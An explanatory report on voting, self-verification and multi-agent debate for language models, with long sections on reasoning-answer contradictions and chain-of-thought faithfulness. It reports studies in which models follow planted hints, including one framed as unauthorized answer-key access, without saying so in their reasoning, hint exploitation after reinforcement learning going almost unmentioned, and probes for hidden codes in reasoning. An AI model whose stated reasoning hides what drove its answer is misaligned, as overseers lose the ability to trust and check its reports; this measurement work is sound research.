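# Self-consistency voting, chain-of-verification and multi-agent debate: effects on the accuracy and consistency of language-model reasoning

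## What are these methods, and what does consistency mean?

Self-consistency voting, chain-of-verification and multi-agent debate are ways to improve a language model's answers without retraining it. All three use extra computation for each question. In self-consistency voting, a program asks the model the same question several times and returns the most common final answer. In chain-of-verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the facts in the draft, answers them and revises the draft. In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model answer separately, read one another's responses and revise their own.

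Researchers introduced these methods in 2022 and 2023 and have judged them mostly by accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. The methods' effect on the consistency of a model's reasoning is harder to judge, partly because researchers use "consistent" to mean at least five different things.

### How a model produces a response

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software around it picks one token and adds it to the text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the main ways of picking. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after cutting the list down to the most likely candidates. A complete response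 drawn this way is called a sample.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *u*ᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose only two candidates remain, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature *T* of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At 0.5, the higher-scoring candidate's probability rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. As *T* approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

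One unlikely token can change the rest of the response, because every later token depends on it. If the model writes "24 +" where it would usually write "24 −", the rest of the calculation follows from the plus sign. This is usually why a model gives different answers to the same question.

A less obvious source of variation is rounding. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. A different order gives a very slightly different sum, which is sometimes enough to change the top-ranked token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where every response should have been the same, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens,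 and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples showed only answers, but with worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the technique more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models.

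Wei and colleagues also tested whether the steps were responsible. In one test, models wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which allowed extra computation but no reasoning in words. In another, they gave the reasoning only after the answer. Neither version did much better than no reasoning, so for those models the steps had to be written out before the answer to help much. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the technique has since become standard.

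A reasoning model is trained to write long reasoning before it answers, with no worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early, well-known examples. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated), the first version, R1-Zero, was rewarded for a correct final answer and the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and for R1 the company added a reward for keeping to one language. None of these three rewards depended on whether the written steps supported the answer.

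### Voting, self-checking and debate

Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed self-consistency voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (March 2022), two months after the chain-of-thought paper. They wanted to fix a weakness of greedy decoding, which commits the model to a single line of reasoning, so that one mistake decides the answer. Instead, they sampled up to 40 chains per question at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 and kept the most common final answer. They hypothesized that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even by different routes, while faulty chains spread across different answers. With Google's PaLM model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The basic method ignores the reasoning steps, and it needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

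Self-checking methods work on one draft. In the general form, self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside feedback; papers on it appeared in 2022 and 2023. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a more structured version, designed to reduce hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements. In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft list includes Hillary Clinton. The model then writes a question about where Clinton was born, answers "Chicago", and drops her from the final list. A model with its draft in the prompt tends to repeat the draft's mistakes, so in one variant the model answers each checking question in a new prompt without the draft.

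Multi-agent debate appeared in May 2023, four months before chain-of-verification. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* to reduce false facts and implausible jumps in reasoning. Earlier methods had worked within a single instance of a model. Du and colleagues had several instances answer a question, then showed each one the others' responses and asked it to update its answer, over two or more rounds. In a problem about the number of gems in a treasure chest, one instance first answered 225 and another gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the other's solution, the first instance changed its answer to 560 and, a round later, to 595.

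"Debate" has an older meaning in AI safety. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum contest in which two AI agents take turns making short statements and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The contest is meant to help people supervise work that is too complicated to judge directly, and theorists still study the idea, most recently in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026). The exchanges that Du and colleagues set up are meant to produce a better answer, and they have no human judge or winner. In the rest of this report, "debate" refers only to exchanges of this second kind.

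### Five kinds of consistency

The term "self-consistency" is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues use it as the name of a method, and they remarked that their notion of consistency differed slightly from earlier ones. Others use it for a property of a model. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the requirement that no two statements from a system contradict each other. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the coherence of a model's behavior across related inputs. A model can therefore use the method without having the property. This report calls the method "voting" from here on.

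A small problem shows how far the different senses come apart. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many are left? The right answer is 15. Here are five invented samples:

| Sample | Written steps | Where the steps lead | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. 24 − 9 = 15. | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | Selling 9 empties one tray and takes 3 rolls from the next. Two full trays and 3 rolls remain: 12 + 3 = 15. | 15 | 15 |
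| 3 | There are 6 rolls and then 9 rolls. 6 + 9 = 15. | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. 24 − 9 = 15. | 15 | 24 |
| 5 | 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. 9 more makes 33. | 33 | 33 |

The simplest sense of consistency is whether the samples give the same answer. Three of the five samples give 15, so agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer, is 60%, and voting returns the right result. But sample 3 reached 15 by adding two numbers that should not be added, and the count alone does not distinguish it from samples 1 and 2. Real models also reach correct answers by coincidence, as Wei and colleagues found in two of the 50 chains with correct answers that they read.

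*Reasoning-answer coherence* means that a single response's final answer follows from its written reasoning. Sample 4 fails this test because its steps arrive at 15 but its last line gives 24. Sample 3 passes because its bad method does produce 15, and sample 5 passes even though it is wrong from its second step on. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) likewise states that the test does not check correctness. Under its classification, sample 4 would be a "reasoning reversal", where the answer contradicts the reasoning's conclusion. A related fault is "reasoning abandonment", where the answer does not reflect a specific consideration raised in the reasoning. Readers can find these faults from the text alone, but learning how often they occur requires measurement. The vote in this example happens to discard the incoherent sample, but if that sample's steps had ended at 14 and its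 last line had given 15, the vote would have counted it as support for 15.

*Faithfulness* is a stronger requirement: the written reasoning must reflect what actually produced the answer. Sample 1 looks flawless, but the model might have encountered this problem in training. In that case, the answer 15 could have been determined before the first step was written, and the steps could have played no part in producing it. Rereading them cannot rule this out. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that it was an open question what computation actually supports a model's answer.

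Researchers therefore test faithfulness by experiment. They might add a remark to the prompt that the answer is probably 33. If the model switches to 33 and its steps never mention the remark, the steps have left out a cause of the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which misleading cues changed models' answers but the stated reasoning did not mention them. Researchers also compare the model's answers with and without a chain of thought. If the answers match, the chain may have been unnecessary. For a sum as easy as this one, though, a match proves little about faithfulness, because the steps could be unnecessary and still be a true account of how the model reached its answer.

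Both properties are harder to study when a company withholds a model's chain of reasoning. Santano received only summaries of the reasoning from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 under the default settings. Comparing a summary with an answer may miss a contradiction that the summary left out.

*Cross-question consistency* means that a model's answers to logically related questions can all be true together. Suppose the model says that a baker made 24 rolls and that 15 are left after 9 sales. Asked in a separate conversation how many rolls the baker must have sold if 15 remain, it says 10. Grading each answer separately would show two right and one wrong, but would miss the contradiction between them, since selling 10 rolls and having 15 left means the baker made 25. Chen and colleagues study a version of this that they call compositional consistency. If a model answers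 24 to "4 × 6", it should give the same answer to "4 × 6 − 9" as to "24 − 9". The GPT-3 and GPT-4 models they tested often failed such checks. Newer reasoning models do better but not perfectly. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) still found contradictions in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini on questions about the order of points on a line and about family trees.

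A model can be consistent across questions and still be wrong, because a stable misconception produces the same mistake each time. A model that always takes 4 × 6 to be 26 can answer 17 to every version of the baker's problem and never contradict itself. Similarly, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a medical case study, models that applied concepts more consistently were also more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after the researchers adjusted for benchmark performance.

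The last sense is *agreement between models*, which matters for debate. Suppose three instances of a model answer the baker's question with 15, 15 and 33. After they read one another's responses, the third changes its answer to 15, and agreement rises from 67% to 100%. This differs from agreement among separate samples because only the first two instances reached 15 independently. The third had seen two responses that gave 15, and it may have found its own mistake or merely gone along with the majority. Instances can also give the same answer for different reasons. One may use the reasoning of sample 1 and another that of sample 3, and a program that compares only their final answers will record full agreement.

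## How often does a model's reasoning contradict its own answer?

Studies since 2023 have found a mismatch between reasoning and answer in about 1% to 35% of responses. The range is wide partly because researchers count different things. Some count only responses whose steps lead to one answer and whose last line gives another, like sample 4 in the baker's problem. Others also count responses whose reasoning is wrong, missing or too thin. A careful reader can find any of these faults in the text, whereas finding unfaithful reasoning takes an experiment. All the rates in this section are for single responses, and a later section covers whether voting changes them.

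### Contradictions in the text

In an early study, *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus short sentences containing a pronoun and asked whom it referred to. They called a response self-contradictory if correct reasoning led to a wrong answer, if wrong reasoning led to a correct answer, or if two steps contradicted each other. When the models reasoned before answering, between 6% and 35% of responses were self-contradictory, depending on the model and on whether the prompt included worked examples.

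The definition mixes coherence with correctness. It would count sample 3 of the baker's problem, which reached 15 by adding the wrong numbers, even though the answer follows from the steps. Many of the real cases were like this. Liu and colleagues sorted a larger set of responses by fault, using prompts that asked for the answer before the reasoning. Among GPT-3.5's self-contradictory responses to the WinoBias questions, the most common fault by far was begging the question, where a step assumes what it should prove. In one example, an analyst walks to a cashier because "she" needs to make a deposit, and the reasoning assumed that the deposit was the analyst's. Less often, the model picked someone because of the pronoun's gender or misread the sentence. In other cases, the reasoning contained no mistake but overlooked evidence or stopped before connecting it to the answer, and the answer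 was wrong. Only these last cases, and steps that contradict each other, come close to incoherence in this report's sense. Based on the published shares, they made up about 9% of GPT-3.5's responses to questions that go against social stereotypes and 3% of its responses to questions that fit them.

Two authors labeled the responses and agreed closely on the 200 that both labeled. Four computer science students, working from written definitions and examples, matched the authors' labels less closely. Their F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases found, was 0.67. GPT-4 scored 0.52.

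In Santano's 2026 classification, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, checks each response for six faults in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits. The classification does not consider correctness. To test the judge, Santano used 60 transcripts, many of them altered by hand to contain a known fault.

| Fault, in order of checking | What the judge looks for | Share of test cases found |
|---|---|---|
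| Absent reasoning | The text restates the question or offers a generic preamble | 80% |
| Contradictory reasoning | The steps argue for incompatible conclusions | 0% |
| Apparent confusion | The steps build toward no conclusion | 50% |
| Reasoning reversal | The steps end at one conclusion and the answer commits to another | 75% |
| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores a specific consideration that the steps raised | 62% |
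| Perfunctory reasoning | The steps are too thin to have produced the answer | 83% |

Overall, the judge found 71% of the faulty transcripts, which suggests that the published rates are too low. Its flags were right 96% of the time, but that figure may not hold for real transcripts, where faults are much rarer and false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

Santano then ran the judge on responses from three models. On open-ended moral questions, it flagged about 1% of responses from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On multiple-choice questions about a model's own training and situation, the rates ranged from 2% to 26%. Most flags were for absent or perfunctory reasoning, so the rates mostly don't measure contradiction. The 26% rate was for Gemini, whose reasoning Santano could see only in summary, and a summary can make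 full reasoning look thin. Some answers did reverse the reasoning, as when Gemini considered at what stage of its development it would encounter a piece of text from a software build. The summary ended by favoring an evaluation, but Gemini answered "pretraining".

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a narrower count, from 11 small models that answer questions about images. A judge model identified the answer that the reasoning supported and compared it with the final one, without seeing the correct answer. In one response, the reasoning put the length of a line at about 5 centimeters, but the final answer was 4. Averaged over five benchmarks, between 1.2% and 5.6% of all responses had a correct final answer that their own reasoning contradicted. These figures exclude contradictions that ended in a wrong answer. An ordinary accuracy score counts the responses with correct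 answers as successes, despite the contradiction. When the researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, they found that it had caught over 85% of the real contradictions, and that over 90% of those it flagged were real.

*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher rates of contradiction in text-only reasoning models, but it looked only at questions where a change to the prompt had already changed the model's answer. In the smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters, the answer reached in the thinking differed from the answer given afterward in over 30% of these cases. The rate on ordinary questions could be far lower.

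### Reasoning that leaves out a cause

None of these counts would include a response whose steps support its answer but played no part in producing it. Turpin and colleagues introduced a test for this in 2023. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), they gave the model worked examples biased toward a certain answer, and the model's answer followed the bias while its reasoning gave some other explanation.

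Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a later form of the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question with no hint. Young then picked one of the wrong options at random, say C, and asked again with a hint toward it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switched to C, Young took the hint to be the cause. A judge model then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches for which the judge found such an acknowledgment.

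Across 498 questions and about 10,000 switches, models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters explained almost none of the difference. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a statement that the model itself had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. The last two hints resemble what a model reads in a debate. A later section covers the reasoning that debaters write after they switch.

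Young also cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which found much lower rates of acknowledgment, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. The two DeepSeek-R1 figures don't show progress, because Young's study used more explicit hints and its judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgment. The model may also have changed between the studies.

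Changing only the judge can change the measured rate considerably. The rates above use Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. When Young instead used a program that searched for telling phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The program accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. For this hint, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

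Where the acknowledgment appears also matters, because reasoning models write their thinking separately from the answer text that a user sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found that someone who read only the answer text would miss more than half of the cases in which a hint had influenced the model. In 11.8% of cases, neither the thinking nor the answer text mentioned the hint. These figures also rely on finding a mention of the hint, so they probably understate how often models fail to acknowledge its influence.

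If a model switches to the hinted option without mentioning the hint, that is good evidence that its reasoning left something out, but not proof, because models sometimes change their answers by chance. Yang and colleagues allowed for this by asking each question several times and subtracting the ordinary rate of disagreement, whereas Young asked once with each hint and once without. The test also covers only causes that researchers have planted, so a model that acknowledges every hint may still give a false account of how it solves an ordinary problem.

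*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments in favor of C, and those arguments might then decide the answer. To test this, the paper takes responses that failed the hint test and replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, then by that standard the reasoning was part of the cause, though it still doesn't tell a reader where the idea of C came from.

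### Does the answer depend on the steps?

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues devised several tests that altered a model's reasoning but left the question unchanged. In one, they replaced the chain of thought with dots. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In the early-answering probe, the researchers cut the chain off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. Suppose the baker's chain stops after "4 × 6 = 24 rolls". If the model already answers 15, it did not need the written subtraction. The full chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on grade-school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The tasks where reasoning raised accuracy most were not always the ones where answers depended on it most. On a set of logic questions, the chain added only one percentage point of accuracy,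 yet answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except algebra.

In the inserted-mistake probe, another model rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. One problem said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. Here the answer depended on the steps. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the steps or may have noticed the mistake and worked around it, as reasoning models often do.

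The paraphrase probe tests whether the wording of a reasoning chain carries hidden information. If a model used particular phrases as a private code, someone else's rewording would destroy the code and accuracy would fall. A second model reworded the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed almost the same. This is evidence against a hidden code in this model, but it doesn't show whether the plain meaning of the steps accurately described how the model reached its answer.

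Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to see what the model was doing, so they were cautious about what the probes could establish. Each probe can rule out one way for reasoning to be unfaithful. An answer that never changes under a probe shows only that the steps were unnecessary, and steps that do affect the answer may still omit something else that influenced it, as the hint test shows.

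On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, larger models also depended less on the written steps, and every model depended on them less when the sums were easier. This is probably because a capable model can often answer without writing anything down. If so, a strong model's reasoning on an easy question is weak evidence of how it got the answer, even when the steps are clear.

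### Training on correct answers can make contradictions more common

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer and ignores whether the steps support it. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested what this does to models that answer questions about images and video. They measured coherence as a consistency rate:

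consistency rate = (1 / *N*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of test questions, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, labels the answer to question *i* consistent with the reasoning before it, and 0 if not.

The researchers started with a version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B already trained on written examples of reasoning. They trained it further with rewards for correct answers, the required format and a suitable length. They also trained a second version with an added reward for consistency. The table gives results on MathVista, which has mathematical questions about images, and MMVU, which has expert-level questions about videos.

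| Version | MathVista: consistency | MathVista: accuracy | MMVU: consistency | MMVU: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85.2% | 68.0% | 82.3% | 61.3% |
| Ordinary rewards | 81.3% | 70.4% | 79.7% | 60.8% |
| Added consistency reward | 87.5% | 71.5% | 82.8% | 65.6% |

Training with ordinary rewards lowered consistency by 3.9 points on one benchmark and 2.6 on the other. Huang and colleagues point to two ways this could happen. Training makes sound steps less likely when the last line gives the wrong option, and it reinforces bad steps when the answer happens to be right. In another model they examined, Video-R1-7B, 18.4% of MMVU responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, and 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer.

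On its own, the drop would be weak evidence. It is small enough for errors by the judge to matter, and the human check covered only 50 responses per benchmark. In the experts' ratings, consistency fell from 88% to 82% on MathVista (three responses) and from 86% to 82% on MMVU (two responses).

Jia and colleagues found a larger version of the same effect, starting from a model of the same family. The share of all responses with a correct answer that their own reasoning contradicted was 3.8% before reinforcement learning and 6.7% after training on correct answers alone. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points, but by only 1.8 when the researchers excluded answers that the reasoning contradicted. On one mathematics benchmark, the share of all responses with a contradiction stayed above 20% and kept rising during training. Both experiments used models with 7 billion parameters and questions with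 pictures or video, so the size of the effect in large text-only models is an open question.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose adding a second answer to each training attempt. After the model has reasoned and answered, a program shuffles the answer options and gives the model its reasoning again. If the reasoning supports an option, the model should pick that option wherever it now appears. The model receives a bonus of 1 if both answers are correct, 0.9 if only one is, 0.3 if it gives the same wrong answer twice, and 0 otherwise. Without the bonus for repeating a wrong answer, accuracy on MMVU fell from 65.6% to 64.3%. The extra step raised training time by 24%.

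As the table shows, consistency recovered to slightly above its starting level, and accuracy also improved. The gain was larger when the researchers tested the shuffling directly. With its reasoning held fixed, the model kept the same answer on MMVU 31% of the time before reinforcement learning, 50% after training with ordinary rewards and 75% with the consistency reward. By this measure, ordinary rewards also helped. The researchers attribute this pattern to the example reasoning, which often ended with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)" that points to the wrong option once the order changes. The shuffling test therefore partly measures a habit of naming letters, and the judge's consistency rate measures coherence better.

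Jia and colleagues rewarded reasoning steps as well as correct answers. They had a model solve each training problem eight times, and where more than three attempts were correct, another model listed the steps that the correct ones shared. During training, a judge gave credit for each listed step that appeared in the reasoning. Correct answers with contradictory reasoning fell to 2.0% of responses, compared with 6.7% when only answers were rewarded. Each training step took about 40% longer.

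Neither remedy tests whether the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer, and rewarding models for correct answers does not seem to encourage them to mention it all. According to Young, the 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

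## How does voting over several answers raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

To hold a vote, a program finds the final answer in each sample, usually by looking for a fixed phrase such as "The answer is", and returns the answer that occurs most often. Wang and colleagues write the rule as

answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[*a*ᵢ = *a*]

Here *a*ᵢ is the final answer of sample *i*. The bracket equals 1 when *a*ᵢ is the same as *a* and 0 otherwise, and argmax returns the *a* with the highest total.

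In one of their examples, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled answer, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both samples gave the correct answer, 25.

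Voting over 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. A version of GPT-3 also gained 17.9 points, but the much weaker UL2 rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each sample by the probability the model assigned to it, adjusted for length. With this weighting, PaLM scored 74.1%, no better than with a plain count, because it assigned nearly all its samples about the same probability.

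### Why the count often favors the right answer

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that each sample is right with probability *p*. For an odd number of votes *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

P(right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* samples are right. With *p* = 60% and five votes, the chance of exactly three right samples is 34.6%, of four 25.9% and of five 7.8%. These add up to about 68%. If *p* is 40%, the same sum gives about 32%, so the vote does worse than a single sample.

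With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority because it only needs more votes than any other answer. The outcome therefore depends on how the remaining votes are spread across the wrong answers. The table gives the chance that the vote picks the right answer in four invented cases, with ties broken at random.

| How one sample's answers are distributed | 1 sample | 5 votes | 101 votes |
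|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60%, wrong 40% | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| Right 40%, wrong 60% | 40% | 32% | 2% |
| Right 40%, six wrong answers at 10% each | 40% | 60% | over 99% |
| Right 40%, one wrong answer at 50%, another at 10% | 40% | 39% | 14% |

In each of the last three rows, a single sample has a 40% chance of being right. A vote over 101 samples is nearly certain to be right in one of those rows and usually wrong in the other two.

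In general, as the number of samples grows, voting converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. Voting therefore depends on faulty chains ending in different answers, as Wang and colleagues hypothesize they do. Arithmetic problems often meet this condition because a slip can produce almost any number. Wrong answers are more likely to agree on a multiple-choice question, which has only a few wrong options, and they always agree on a yes/no question, which has only one.

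### How quickly the gains shrink

How many samples a question needs depends on how far the leading answer is ahead. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, measure the lead with a margin:

*m* = (√*p*₁ − √*p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the model's most likely and second most likely answers. The chance that a vote over *x* samples fails to pick the most likely answer falls roughly as exp(−*mx*). If the most likely answer has a probability of 40% and its rivals have 10% each, the margin *m* is 0.1. If the top two answers have probabilities of 50% and 40%, the margin is about 0.0056, and the vote needs about 18 times as many samples to be as reliable.

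Questions in a benchmark have different margins. The first few samples settle those with large margins, and later samples mostly affect near-ties. Averaged over the benchmark, the avoidable error therefore falls as a power law, much more slowly than the exponential fall on any one question. In the main case that Feng and colleagues analyze, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so going from 10 samples to 40 halves it, and halving it again takes 160. The rest of the error comes from questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and more samples don't reduce it.

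Their tests with small open models followed this pattern on free-response mathematics. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy often rose and fell irregularly as the number of samples grew. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, which gave most of the gain in their experiments.

Gains also tend to be smaller for models that are already accurate. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) compared a single sampled answer with a vote over ten.

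| Model | GSM8K: one sample | GSM8K: vote | MATH: one sample | MATH: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2% | 92.2% | 39.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 94.5% | 71.9% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.9% | 96.9% | 65.1% | 68.6% |

Starting accuracy does not explain everything. Llama 3.3 70B had more room to improve on MATH than Qwen3-8B did, but it gained less.

When a model already answers almost every question correctly, voting uses many extra tokens for each error it corrects. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On all or part of a set of 500 MATH problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% with one response to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which took about 15 times the tokens. Voting over 15 responses removed four-fifths of the errors, but only 2% of the single responses had been wrong. The smaller Flash-Lite gained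 0.4 points, or one question out of 250, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. That gain took about 20 times the tokens.

Flash-Lite's accuracy on the mathematics problems also fell slightly beyond 15 samples, and Loo concludes that extra samples add noise when a model is already reliable. The evidence for this is weak, because the drop is small for a test of this size and Loo had another model read the samples and choose the most consistent answer, so the mistakes may have come from that model. Simply counting the answers becomes more reliable with more samples whenever the right answer is the most likely one.

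### Getting the same answer from fewer samples

Drawing a fixed number of samples for every question wastes computation on easy ones. Adaptive stopping, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids some of this waste. The program draws samples one at a time and stops once the answers agree enough (*Adaptive Self-Consistency*, 2026).

To decide what is enough, the program looks at the two leading answers, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ votes, and estimates the probability that the runner-up is really the more likely of the two:

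P(runner-up is ahead) = ∫ Beta(*x*; *n*₁ + 1, *n*₂ + 1) d*x*, from *x* = 0 to ½

The variable *x* is the leader's true share of the votes for the two answers, and the Beta distribution describes which values of *x* are plausible given the counts. Suppose the program stops when the probability that *x* is below one half drops under 5%. This probability is 6.25% after three identical answers and about 3% after four, so the program stops at four. If one of the early samples disagrees, the program stops at six votes to one, when the probability is 3.5%. Loo reports that Aggarwal and colleagues used up to 7.9 times fewer samples with this method and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

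Other variants also use the model's confidence. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) accepts a single response if the model's confidence in it is high enough, and otherwise keeps sampling and gives confident responses more weight. On GSM8K with the small model Gemma-3-4B, this cut computation by about 70% compared with voting over a fixed number of responses. Most of that saving comes from stopping early, whether or not confidence is used. Compared with stopping by count alone, weighting by confidence saved a further 18% to 41%, and accuracy changed by less than one point. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also combines votes with the model's own probabilities, and reports accuracy similar to that of voting alone with half the sampling.

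A user with many questions and a fixed total number of samples can also give some questions more samples than others. *PETS* uses a short warm-up stage to learn which questions need more. Feng and colleagues' method, Blend-ASC, keeps a running estimate of how settled the vote on each question is and gives the next sample to one of the least settled. To match a 64-sample vote, it needed 6.8 times fewer samples on average at a temperature of 0.8, and 3.1 times fewer at a temperature of 1. These figures cover only questions where the model's most likely answer is right. Nobody can know in advance which questions those are, and on the others a more efficient vote reaches the wrong answer with fewer samples.

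### Answers that a program cannot count

Counting works when samples that agree produce the same number or letter, but two good summaries of a report will almost never match word for word. A simple solution for computer code is to run all the sampled programs on the same inputs and group those that produce the same output. Essays, explanations and lists need another method.

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the responses into one prompt and asked the model to pick the most consistent one. In one example, where each answer was a list of names and no two lists matched, the model chose the list whose names appeared most often across the others. With eight responses from PaLM 2-L, this method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary vote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions,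 it raised the share of truthful free-form answers from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7%.

The method depends on the model's ability to read and compare many long texts at once. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the model compared 16 responses, and Chen, Aksitov and colleagues suggest that long prompts and poor counting caused the drop. Some of the benefit may also be largely unrelated to consistency. On summaries, asking for the most detailed response instead of the most consistent one improved scores by about two more points.

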